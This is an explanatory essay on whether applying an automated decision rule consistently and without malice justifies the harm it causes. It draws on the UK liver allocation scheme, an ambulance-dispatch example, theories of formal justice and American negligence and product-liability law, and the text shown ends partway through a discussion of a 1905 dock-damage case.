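# Is a consistent, well-meant decision rule enough to justify harm done by an automated system?

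## What does it mean for an automated decision to be consistent?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people that officials and company staff used to make themselves. Computers now approve loan applications, pick taxpayers for audit and grant or refuse visas, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues noted in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). When someone complains that a decision left them worse off, the system's operator often replies that it applied the same rule to everyone and that nobody meant any harm.

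The reply has some merit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that bureaucracy arose partly to curb the moods and inconsistencies of individual officials. Software can follow a procedure more consistently than a group of clerks can. But whether the reply justifies the harm depends first on what "the same rule" means.

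A *decision rule* is a procedure that maps the facts of a case to an outcome. People may write the rule, as when a benefits agency turns its eligibility regulations into a program, or it may be learned from data. An essay grader trained on teachers' past marks imitates human judgement, while a lender's model trained on repayment histories learns whatever patterns best predict who will repay. Both are *learned models*, which are decision rules produced by training rather than written by a person. This difference matters to anyone inspecting the rule because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, a learned model's source code shows how the model was trained but not the rule that training produced.

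A decision rule makes a *harmful trade-off* when it benefits some people by accepting a harm, or a higher risk of harm, to others. The British system for allocating donated livers makes such a trade-off with every offer. Since 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it has aimed to give each liver to the patient who will benefit most. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* For each patient on the national list, a learned model with 28 variables predicts survival with and without the liver. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The others keep waiting, and 69 people died waiting in a single year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

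### Four senses of consistency

Write *f* for the rule in use and *x* for the facts of a case, so that *f(x)* is the outcome. An operator who calls the system consistent could mean any of these:

- *Repeatability*: the same input gives the same output each time. Run *f* on *x* twice and the answers match.
- *Like treatment*: cases alike in the relevant respects get the same or nearly the same outcome. If *x* and *y* differ only in ways that should not matter, *f(x)* and *f(y)* are the same or close.
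- *Rule conformity*: decisions match the rule that the decision-maker has announced. If *g* is the announced rule, *f(x)* = *g(x)* in every case.
- *Stable trade-offs*: the same harm weighs against the same benefit at the same rate from case to case.

Repeatability is easy to achieve with ordinary software, but it doesn't guarantee that similar people are treated alike. Creel and Hellman (2022) observe in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an algorithm will produce the same result on the same inputs, and they treat the possibility that two relevantly similar applicants get different results as a separate worry. For example, a lending model might approve an applicant who types her address as "Flat 2" and refuse her equally solvent neighbour who types "Apartment 3", and give the same two results every time it runs.

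The liver scheme follows its rule, but its decisions are not always repeatable. At one stage a random draw sends a tenth of livers to a separate pathway for patients with less common conditions. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 491 of 4,910 livers went this way, in line with the percentages built into the scheme. Repeating the draw for the same liver could send it to a different patient without breaking the scheme's rule.

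A program can also apply the wrong rule consistently. On 11 September 2019, when new kidney and pancreas schemes were introduced, an "unexpected and untested change" entered the liver scheme and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. It remained until 19 September. Such a fault need not make outputs vary, because a program with a wrong line of code repeats the same mistake each time. The program still lacks what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity", which requires an announced set of rules to be applied consistently in each case.

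Suppose a hospital's duty manager resets, every Monday, how many days of waiting count for as much as one step in severity. Staff who obey have rule conformity without stable trade-offs. The liver scheme has had a milder version of this. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the weight of one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero. An inpatient without cancer could therefore score differently before and after the May change on an identical record. The prediction changed, but the scheme still put the larger predicted benefit first. Changing the estimates can also improve decisions, even though it makes them less stable. The earlier model had wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer than the same patient without it, and the 2022 revision corrected the resulting bias.

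A system can also make the same trade-offs every time and still treat similar cases differently. For example, an emergency line might always give a given medical risk the same weight but underestimate that risk when the caller has an unfamiliar accent. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned Seattle's fire department that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, and that the department used AI on live medical calls in 2023 without addressing the warning.

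Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, draws a coarser distinction, between consistency of process and consistency of outcome. This fits the liver lottery, where the process is constant and the outcome varies, but it groups a program that breaks its announced rule with one whose exchange rate drifts. The finer division is useful because the operator and the complainant tend to have different senses of consistency in mind. An operator who says "We applied the same rule to everyone" is, strictly, reporting rule conformity. A person who has just lost out will hear a promise of like treatment, which is harder to keep because people are alike or unlike only relative to some purpose. Creel and Hellman give the example of a tall man and a short woman who are alike for a factory's purposes, because they are equally good at making widgets, but not for a basketball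 team's.

### The sufficiency claim

The other half of the operator's reply is a claim of *non-malice*, which means having no aim to harm anyone or to disadvantage a group protected by discrimination law. This condition applies to the people who design, choose and run the system. It is a weak condition, because they can meet it even if they foresee a harm, dismiss a warning or work carelessly.

The liver scheme is about as consistent as any system could be. Its model predicts a patient's survival over only the next five years, apparently because five-year data were easy to get. A patient group objected in 2015, before the scheme began, that this cap would understate what younger people stand to gain, but the cap stayed. Under the old arrangements, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News reported that the gap had grown to 156 days by 2023. Narayanan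 and colleagues criticise the scheme severely, but they also say that its developers are doing their best to save lives.

Put the two halves together and the result is the *sufficiency claim*: a consistent rule applied without malice is enough to justify the harm it causes. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The decision came from a decision rule that the operator applies consistently.
2. Nobody who designed, chose or ran the system acted with malice.
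3. A person harmed by a consistent rule has no valid complaint about how the operator applied it.
4. A person harmed without malice has no valid complaint about what the operator was trying to do.
5. A harm that leaves its victim with neither complaint needs no further justification.
6. So the harm done by this decision needs no further justification.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about a particular system. Premises 3 to 5 are moral claims, which an operator who gives the short form of the reply does not state. Premise 3 also depends on what "consistent" means. If it means only repeatable, the premise is false, as the neighbour's case in "Apartment 3" shows. We should assess the strongest version of the claim, in which the system is consistent in all four senses, but premise 1 is then much harder to establish.

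Nothing in the six lines is about whether the rule is a good one, so the sufficiency claim differs from the more familiar defence that a rule is justified by its content. When BBC News put the complaints of younger patients to NHS Blood and Transplant, its chief nurse answered that there are too few livers to go round and that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list by treating those most in need. She defended the rule's content rather than its uniformity, and her argument could succeed even if the sufficiency claim fails.

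### Two kinds of arbitrariness

Drawing on Creel and Hellman, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two complaints people make when they call a decision arbitrary, and this distinction most challenges premise 5. In *procedural arbitrariness*, the decision-maker decides ad hoc or applies a rule unevenly, so the result depends on which official opened the file, or on what day. In *substantive arbitrariness*, the decision-maker applies a rule evenly, but the rule lacks good reasons. Their example is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach makes no exceptions and bears no runner any ill will, the choice is arbitrary because sneaker colour doesn't help a team win races.

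Consistency removes only procedural arbitrariness. Programming the coach's rule into a computer would eliminate any lapses in applying it, but the rule would be just as foolish. Kroll and colleagues devote much of their article to techniques for proving that a system followed its announced rules, but they accept that such a proof does not show that the rules are good policy.

Learned models can still have this problem, because their reasons are only as good as the target people choose for them to predict. Training gives weight to a criterion only so far as it helps to predict that target, so a model trained on enough race results would ignore sneaker colour unless it really did go with speed. The liver scheme's five-year cap shows how much the choice of target can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a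 patient of 65 would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 11. If nothing beyond year five counts, the gains become 2 and 4, so the liver goes to the older patient. The same calculation applies to everyone on the list, but it leaves out most of what the scheme was meant to measure.

The sneaker case shows that a decision can pass both of the operator's tests and still have no good reason behind it. None of this yet proves that the coach, or the liver scheme, *wrongs* anybody. Creel and Hellman themselves argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by an employer or lender generally does not wrong anyone.

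### One ambulance, two calls

Suppose two people, A and B, each call for an ambulance and only one is free. Sending it to A at once would raise A's chance of survival from 40% to 60%, while sending it to B at once would raise B's from 70% to 85%. The system always sends the ambulance to the person whose chance of survival it would raise by more percentage points. A would gain 20 points and B would gain 15, so the system sends the ambulance to A, and B dies.

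The case is deliberately simpler than current practice. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, but the emergency communications professionals who responded thought it should start with routine work such as transcription and translation. We assume that the estimates are accurate, that the system is consistent in all four senses and that nobody wished B ill. There is also a reason for the rule, because serving A gives an expected 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 survivors, against 0.40 + 0.85 = 1.25 for serving B, or five more survivors in every hundred such pairs of calls.

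B's family could make three complaints. The first is that the system misapplied the rule, either because it misheard the call or because last week it sent the ambulance to the person who stood to gain less. Proof of consistency is a good answer to much of this complaint, and a complete answer under the example's assumptions.

The family could instead attack the *rule*. Why count percentage points? Other rules are just as easy to apply uniformly, and some of them would have sent the ambulance to B:

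| Send the ambulance to the caller with... | A | B | Served |
|---|---|---|---|
| the larger gain in percentage points | 20 | 15 | A |
| the lower chance of survival if left waiting | 40% | 70% | A |
| the larger proportional cut in the risk of death | 60% to 40%, a third | 30% to 15%, a half | B |
| the higher chance of survival once served | 60% | 85% | B |

All four rules could be perfectly consistent and free of malice, so neither property can explain why B's family should accept the one the operator chose. Liver patients have made a similar complaint. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) objects to the five-year cap itself and asks for more weight on the years of life beyond it. The president of the British Transplantation Society had told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is true of every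 rule for sharing something scarce, so it is not a reason to keep the present one. The committee reviewing the scheme has since finished its work, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* describes the next phase as implementation.

Or the family could accept the rule and object to the shortage behind it. With a second ambulance, nobody would have had to choose, and B's risk of death would have been 15% instead of 30%. This complaint may belong with whoever set the ambulance budget, not with whoever runs the dispatch software. If one public body does both, it cannot treat the shortage as outside its control. The supply of livers depends largely on how many people agree to donate, so scarcity is a better excuse for an operator that allocates livers than for a city that bought one ambulance.

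## Why would consistency or good intent justify a harm at all?

An operator who says that everyone got the same rule is appealing to an old idea about justice, usually put as "treat like cases alike". In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divides this precept into a fixed part, the instruction itself, and a part that varies, the test of which cases count as alike. When officials apply a law, the law supplies the test. They apply a law against murder justly if they apply it to everyone who has done what it forbids and to nobody else, without prejudice or self-interest.

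In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) calls this *formal justice*, meaning the impartial and consistent administration of laws and institutions, whatever their principles. Neither he nor Hart thought it was enough to make those laws or institutions just. Hart gives the example of a law that bars black people from public parks. Officials could administer it justly, convicting only people who had broken it and only after a fair trial, and the law would still be unjust. Rawls accepts that a slave society could apply its rules evenly, but he thought consistency had some value even when the rules were bad.

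### What consistency is good for

Rawls argues that officials who stick to the rules honour the expectations people have formed in good faith and don't let money or friendship sway them. Even when a law is unjust, the people subject to it "at least know what is demanded" and can try to protect themselves. Arbitrary treatment would take that small security away from people who are already badly off.

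The handbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an automated speed camera that gives the same fine to every driver over the limit, politicians included. Drivers can read the limit on a sign and slow down. Consistency helps a patient on the liver waiting list much less. It protects her from an official who might favour a friend, but she can hardly work out her score in advance from a model with 28 variables, and she can't change her age to improve it. Predictability helps only people who know the rule and can act on it, and a learned model can be perfectly repeatable without giving anyone that chance.

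Predictable rules can also treat unlike cases alike. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer argues that courts follow precedent to secure benefits such as stability and constraint on decision-makers, and that this sometimes requires them to ignore relevant differences between cases. The speed camera also ignores a relevant difference when it fines a driver rushing to a sick relative in hospital.

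Consistency might also matter as evidence that an institution is not grossly unjust. Rawls reports a view he associates with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, that grossly unjust institutions seldom apply their rules evenly because people who despise the rights of others won't let scruples about procedure stop them. Rawls found this plausible but did not examine it. Even if it is true of human officials, who need some scruple to apply a rule against their own interest, it transfers badly to software. A program needs no scruples to apply a rule evenly, so its consistency is weak evidence about the people behind it.

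### Does even treatment have value of its own?

These benefits are all effects of consistency, and any of them may be missing in a particular case. Anyone who holds that a consistent, well-meant rule is enough to justify harm therefore needs to argue that treating people alike is itself part of justice, so that people receive some justice even under a bad rule.

In *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, Lyons (1985) argues that the precept of treating like cases alike fails to show that courts have some reason to follow every precedent, however regrettable. Lyons reads the precept first as a purely formal principle and then as a demand for moral consistency, and finds that neither reading supports that conclusion. Moral consistency doesn't support it because a judge who regrets last year's ruling can become consistent by disowning it, without inflicting it on anyone else. Lyons allows that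 a practice of precedent may have other justifications.

In *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen takes the argument further by imagining a court that treats every case unjustly but systematically, so that similar defendants suffer similar injustice. Through a series of mistakes, the court then handles a single case justly. Nobody notices, and nobody ends up better or worse off than they would have been. Thomsen sees no reason for the court to regret the lapse, and concludes that treating like cases alike has no value of its own, though a norm of doing so may make decisions quicker and more accurate.

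This argument depends heavily on the stipulation that nobody's fate changes. A defender of consistency could reply that the unfairness lies in like people meeting different fates. Thomsen discusses an example from Alfonso Ruiz Miguel that seems to support this reply. The law allows an office a day to produce a certificate, but the office usually takes five minutes. One day, a clerk who has been quarrelling with an applicant tells him to come back tomorrow. The clerk is obeying the law but still seems to wrong the man. Thomsen attributes our reaction to the clerk's spite, the man's humiliation and the fact that he fares worse than everyone else.

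One of Thomsen's reviewers had the opposite intuition about the unjust court, and further argument seems unlikely to settle the disagreement. But neither intuition gives the sufficiency claim much support, because the argument that Lyons attacks offers only *some* justification for repeating a bad decision. A person harmed by the decision can agree that there was some reason for it while denying that there was enough.

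### Alike in what respect?

A more radical objection holds that the precept has no content at all. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argues that it tells us nothing until we add a standard from elsewhere, and is superfluous once we have. As Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "alike" meant that, the precept would apply to nobody.
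2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "alike" meant that, everyone would have to get the same treatment.
3. So "alike" must mean alike in a respect that matters morally, and only a moral standard can pick that out.
4. The same standard says how to treat the people it covers.
5. Once we have the standard, the precept adds only that people should get what the standard prescribes for them.

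Suppose a lender claims to treat like applicants alike. If "like" means "given the same score by our model", the claim is true of every possible model and means only that the lender follows its own rule. If it means "equally able to repay", the claim is substantive, but the lender has to defend ability to repay as the right standard and show that the model tracks it.

The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen had shown the precept to be insufficient, which is obvious, but not meaningless. He argued that we need it because it establishes that differences in treatment matter in the first place. Burton replied that rules are empty by the same test. The US Constitution protects "freedom of speech", but those words don't settle whether hanging the governor in effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether it is more like making a speech against the governor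 or more like hanging someone. Exact software still depends on such judgements, because somebody has to decide how to turn the facts of a case into inputs, including whether "Flat 2" and "Apartment 3" are the same sort of address.

Peters (1997), in *Equality Revisited*, agrees with Westen that the traditional precept is a tautology, but finds a version that isn't, in which the treatment one person has received is itself a reason to treat an identically placed person the same way. This version matters mainly when the first person's treatment was wrong, since otherwise the second person was entitled to the same treatment anyway. An operator who relied on it would therefore have a reason to repeat earlier mistakes. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, formalise the precept and reach a similar result. They find that it is not vacuous, but that it determines the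 outcome of far more cases than we would want, often in ways that most theorists would reject.

### Where bias can enter

If the justification depends mainly on the standard, it matters how people chose it. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick distinguished *first-level bias*, the uneven application of a standard, from *second-level bias*, the choice of a standard partly because it would exclude a certain group.

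Nozick's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a much smaller share of women than of men overall, yet each department admitted men and women at roughly equal rates. Women had applied mostly to departments with few places per applicant. The statistics therefore suggested that the departments were applying their standards evenly. But comparing acceptance rates within departments could not show why those departments were so small. Nozick raised the possibility, without asserting it, that the university gave them less money because women studied those subjects.

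He added in a note that a choice of standard can be arbitrary without being discriminatory. The coach who picks runners by their sneakers chooses arbitrarily, and so do designers who adopt a standard from habit or because the data were available. A standard can be arbitrary even when people apply it consistently and without malice. Audits of outcomes may not reveal the problem, because the evidence is in the record of why people chose one standard over another.

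### Dworkin's checkerboard

Ronald Dworkin offered the most ambitious defence of consistency in *Law's Empire* (1986). He argued that *integrity*, which requires a government to act on a single coherent set of principles towards everyone, is an ideal separate from justice and fairness. His evidence was our reaction to what he called checkerboard laws. Suppose a legislature is split over abortion and compromises by allowing it for women born in even years and forbidding it for women born in odd ones. The compromise divides power fairly, because each camp gets a share of what it wants. It also prevents some of what each camp regards as injustice, so each should prefer it to total defeat. Yet hardly anyone would accept it, and Dworkin concluded that our objection must rest on integrity.

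A sceptic has a simpler explanation, which is that birth year is irrelevant to the decision, so the law wrongs each woman it turns away. But suppose Dworkin is right. Integrity is then a demand on the reasons behind a rule, and the birth-year law fails to meet it because the law lacks a principle that could explain why birth year should matter. Yet a computer could apply the law without error, and the legislators who voted for it need not wish any woman ill. A checkerboard law like this is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a consistent, well-meant rule is enough to justify harm. The liver scheme also seems to fall short of this demand, because its five-year cap fits badly with its stated aim.

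### Meaning no harm

One argument that good intent can help justify a harm comes from the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose can be permissible as a side effect. The standard form sets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not aim at the harm, the harm is not the means to the good, and the good is weighty enough to justify the harm. A common example contrasts a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale.

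Sending the ambulance to A easily meets the first three conditions. B's death doesn't help A, who would have had the same chance of survival if B had never called. But good intentions can't satisfy the fourth condition, which requires someone to compare what A gains with what B loses. Premise 5 of the sufficiency claim is that no such comparison is needed. So even the doctrine that gives intention its largest role in ethics doesn't support the claim.

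T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intention seldom affects whether an act is permissible. People deciding what they may do consider who will be helped and who will be hurt, not their own motives. Suppose the designer of the dispatch system secretly despises people like B. If sending the ambulance to A was right, it is still right, and the designer's feelings are no reason to divert it. His contempt does change what the decision means to B's family, and it gives them good reason to blame him. By the same reasoning, a designer's good intentions can't make a bad rule permissible.

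Scanlon did allow exceptions for some acts, such as making a promise, that are wrong when insincere. Intentions can also help predict what someone will do next, which matters for automated systems because operators keep revising them. A designer who wants a group to lose will probably adjust the rule whenever that group starts to do well.

Warren Quinn (1989) defended a version of double effect by arguing that someone who harms people as a means forces them to serve his purposes, which gives them an additional complaint. If Quinn is right, malice can make a harm worse in a way that Scanlon's account misses. But B's family would lack only this additional complaint.

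### Accepting the rule in advance

The operator could repair the claim by adding that the rule is justified because everyone would have accepted it before knowing who would lose. *A Theory of Justice* is the best-known work built on hypothetical agreement. In it, Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position", where nobody knows what place they will occupy.

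The repair works well in the ambulance example. Suppose everyone has the same chance of turning out to be A or B. If the ambulance goes to A, a person's overall chance of survival is (60% + 70%) / 2 = 65%. If it goes to B, the chance is (40% + 85%) / 2 = 62.5%. Anyone who wants to live should prefer that it go to A. Someone who cares only about the worse of the two positions should agree, since the worse chance is 60% if the ambulance goes to A and 40% if it goes to B. The operator can tell B's family that the rule was in B's interest when the city adopted it, which is a far better answer than "we applied the same rule to everyone". Consistency still matters, because B had those odds only if the operator would have followed the rule whoever called.

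But the argument assumed that nobody could tell in advance who would lose. Imagine a city divided by a river, with its only ambulance station on one bank. Every caller has a 50% chance of surviving if left waiting. The ambulance raises this to 70% on the near bank but only 65% on the far bank, because the drive is longer. If the rule is to send the ambulance where it improves the chance of survival more, it always goes to the near bank when calls come from both banks at once.

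| When both banks call | Near-bank caller | Far-bank caller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the larger gain | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Take turns | 60% | 57.5% | 58.75% |
| Always serve the far bank | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |

Someone who didn't know her own address and wanted the best average chance would pick the larger gain. A cautious person would now choose taking turns, because it raises the worse-placed caller's chance from 50% to 57.5%. So even people who agree to ignore their own addresses may disagree about the rule.

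But people know where they live, so a resident of the far bank can see before the first call that she will lose every time the two banks compete. Perhaps she would have accepted the rule if she hadn't known her address, but it has never been in her interest while she has lived there. The operator is asking her to accept a loss because other people gain more. That may be reasonable, especially if the city offers her something in return, such as the next ambulance station. But it needs an argument about how to weigh one person's life against another's, which her hypothetical consent doesn't provide.

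An operator in this situation would have trouble relying on Rawls. He denies that greater advantages to people in one position can justify differences in income or authority that leave others worse off. He also says that his principles govern the basic institutions of society and do not cover allotting goods to particular, known people, which is what a dispatch system or a transplant list does.

The liver scheme's five-year cap also predictably disadvantaged younger patients. A defender could reply that being disadvantaged by age differs from being disadvantaged by address, since a young person who accepts the cap may benefit from it later in life. That might persuade a healthy 26-year-old, but it offers little to one who is already on the waiting list and may not live to be old.

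Automation makes it harder for an operator to claim not to have known who would be harmed. Before a trained model is used for real decisions, its developers can run it on past records and see what kinds of people it would turn down. If the same people keep losing, the operator can no longer say that everyone faced the same risk.

### The complaints that remain

Showing that a rule was applied consistently addresses people's suspicion that an official bent it, and showing that it was designed without malice addresses their suspicion that someone meant to keep them out. A person could accept both and still object that the rule measures the wrong thing, or that it always harms people like her. The argument that people accepted the rule in advance helps answer the second objection, but only if those who lost had a real chance of winning.

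She might also accept that the decision was right but ask for compensation. Hart points out that a law can be unjust "while treating all alike" if it refuses everyone a remedy for injuries that it was morally wrong to inflict. His crudest example is a legal system in which nobody can recover damages for wanton physical harm.

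## Does following a uniform rule defeat a claim in tort?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, usually for money. The most common claim is *negligence*, which means causing harm by taking too little care. Negligent people seldom intend harm, so an operator cannot defeat the claim by showing that it meant no harm. Showing that it applied the same rule to everyone helps more, but rarely decides a case.

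### Where consistency fits in negligence

American courts divide negligence into five elements, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. A claimant has to prove all of them:

- *Duty*: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the claimant.
- *Breach*: the defendant took less care than that.
- *Factual causation*: the harm would not have happened without the breach.
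- *Proximate cause*: the harm is not so remote from the breach that liability would be unjust.
- *Injury*: the claimant suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises.

Consistency bears mainly on breach. If a hospital's staff followed a sensible protocol, that is good evidence that they took care, and if they ignored it, the hospital has to explain why. But a protocol can itself require too little care. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar W. Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent, because breach depends on the risk a person creates, not on the outcome. The friend who hit the mailbox would be no more careful if he drove home drunk every Friday.

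Tort law also does not regulate some common uses of AI, including lending and hiring, as Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*. Someone who is denied a loan because of a badly designed model will usually need another area of law. Tort is most concerned with physical injury, so it fits the ambulance case better than the lender's.

### Honest belief

In 1835 a Shropshire man named Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land. Over five weeks, people repeatedly warned him that the hay's condition made a fire likely. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames destroyed two cottages belonging to his neighbour, Vaughan.

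In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and that he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal replied that people's judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so a test of honest effort would be no rule at all. The court instead asked what caution a person of ordinary prudence would have shown.

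A jury might well have doubted that an insured man who knowingly took the risk was doing his honest best. But the court refused to make honesty the test, so the ruling also covers people who are sincere. Holding everyone to one standard means ignoring how sincerely each person tried to meet it, so the appeal to uniformity works against the defendant. A fire department that had a written warning about accents, as Seattle's did from 2019, could not defeat a negligence claim merely by saying that it had honestly expected the software to handle them.

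### Common practice

An operator might reply that everyone else in the business uses the same system. The leading American case on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the loss of two coal barges off New Jersey. Two tugs were towing the barges north in March 1928 when a gale struck. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts that would have persuaded a prudent master to take shelter, and four other tows had already done so. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were the masters' own sets, which did not work.

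Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

The facts did not really test that principle. Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, since one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. He later cited a clearer example from 1843, in which a schooner broke loose in a gale at Provincetown and ran into another ship. Its owners had left nobody on board, as was the custom in that harbour, but Judge Sprague still held the schooner liable.

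Common practice is evidence of reasonable care. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, so a dispatch service can cite its neighbours' use of the same software in its defence. But it would have to defend the software itself if a claimant showed that all of these services had overlooked a cheap improvement.

The same reasoning can count against people who refuse to automate. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

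### The Hand formula and the second ambulance

In the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand set out a way to decide how much care is enough. The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept her afloat. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, and so should bear part of the loss.

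Hand's answer depended on three quantities: the probability of the accident (*P*), the size of the loss if it happens (*L*), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (*B*). Someone who omits a precaution is in breach if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Now apply the formula to the ambulance service that sent its only vehicle to A when A and B called at once. A second vehicle would have cut B's risk of death from 30% to 15%, which averts 0.15 expected deaths. If two such calls coincide once every three years, the second vehicle averts 0.05 expected deaths a year. Suppose that it costs $200,000 a year to run and that a court values each death at $10 million:

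- *B* = $200,000 a year
- *P* × *L* = 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000 a year

The burden of running a second ambulance is smaller than the expected loss, so the service is in breach, although it applied its dispatch rule consistently. The rule may even be the best possible one for a service with a single ambulance, but the service is careless to run only one.

The result depends on how often calls coincide. The second vehicle is worth its cost if it prevents more than 0.02 deaths a year. In a quieter town where such calls coincide once a decade, it would prevent 0.015 deaths a year, worth $150,000, and the service could do without it. A company that ran one ambulance in every town would therefore be negligent in some of them, even though it applied the same rule everywhere. Hand similarly said of barges that no general rule could settle when an attendant's absence was careless, because the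 danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded.

Abungu cites a critic of the formula, the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that tort law should require people to prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, and not simply defer to cost-benefit analysis. Keating's standard would make the service's position worse. A public ambulance service might still escape liability because courts often refuse to review how public bodies spend their budgets, but a private one would not have that protection.

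Even against a private service, B's family would have to prove that the breach caused the death. An article in Lawfare explains that in a civil case this means showing that it is more than 50% likely. Of every 100 callers in B's position who have to wait, 30 die, but only 15 would die with a second ambulance. Assuming that the ambulance never makes anyone worse, it would have saved 15 of those 30, so the chance that it would have saved B is exactly 50%. B's family would therefore lose, and so would every other family in the same position, even though a second ambulance would have saved half of their relatives. Some American states avoid this result in medical cases by compensating people for a lost chance of survival.

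### The same flaw in every copy

An injured person may also be able to sue the company that made the system. Selbst describes three kinds of product defect in American law. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the blueprint, as when one soda bottle in a batch explodes. A *design defect* is a fault in the blueprint. The third kind is a failure to warn.

Consistency is a good answer to a claim of manufacturing defect, because a unit that matches the blueprint doesn't have one. It can hurt the defendant in a design case, where the claimant argues that every unit repeats the flaw. Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under one, they consider what safety consumers would expect. Under the other, they weigh costs against benefits and consider whether the maker should have used a "reasonable alternative design" to make the product reasonably safe.

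Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells the same speech-recognition software to 1,000 emergency call centres. The software mishears some accents, which causes 0.001 expected deaths a year at each centre. Retraining it on a wider range of voices would cost $2 million. If a death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss at a single centre is $10,000 a year, and few people would think the retraining worthwhile. Across all the centres, the expected loss is one death, or $10 million, a year. Because every centre uses the same software, the company pays for retraining only once, however many centres the flaw affects.

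The claimant still has to show that the alternative is better overall, because retraining might reduce errors for some callers while increasing them for others. Selbst raises a related problem about systems that are better at detecting light-skinned people but still improve safety overall. He asks how to weigh total lives saved against a racial disparity in who is saved, and thinks negligence law has no good answer.

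American law has not fully settled whether AI counts as a product, though Abungu observes that courts and policymakers seem increasingly open to treating it as one. If it does, users would still be responsible for how they use it. Selbst writes that if a doctor relies on software when deciding to discharge a patient, the case is still one of malpractice, and the law expects her to understand her tools well enough to use them with care. Otherwise, professionals could avoid their own duty by using more advanced software.

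### Choices made before the emergency

Courts make allowances for people who have to act in a sudden emergency they did not create. They compare them with a reasonable person in the same emergency, who would have had little time to think. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car may have made the worse choice without being negligent.

This leniency fits badly with an automated decision. The two ambulance calls may arrive within seconds of each other, but the people who wrote the dispatch rule had months to compare alternatives, consult doctors and test the software on old calls. They were also planning specifically for clashes between calls. They could still argue that a particular combination of events was too rare to anticipate, but not that they had no time. The same is true of engineers who decide in advance what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid a crash.

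Cases are harder when a machine creates an emergency for a person. Selbst describes partly automated cars that hand control back to the driver when the computer can't handle a situation, although people are bad at monitoring a road for long periods and then suddenly taking over. A court could require extraordinary attention from these drivers, or only what an average driver can manage. Selbst thinks either approach is defensible, but the first would discourage people from using the technology and the second would leave more injuries uncompensated. The manufacturer has a weaker claim to leniency than the driver because it planned the handover.

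### Paying for a justified choice

A defendant may owe compensation even when the decision was right. On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a storm too violent for it to leave safely. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it broke, sometimes with a stronger one. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 worth of damage to the dock.

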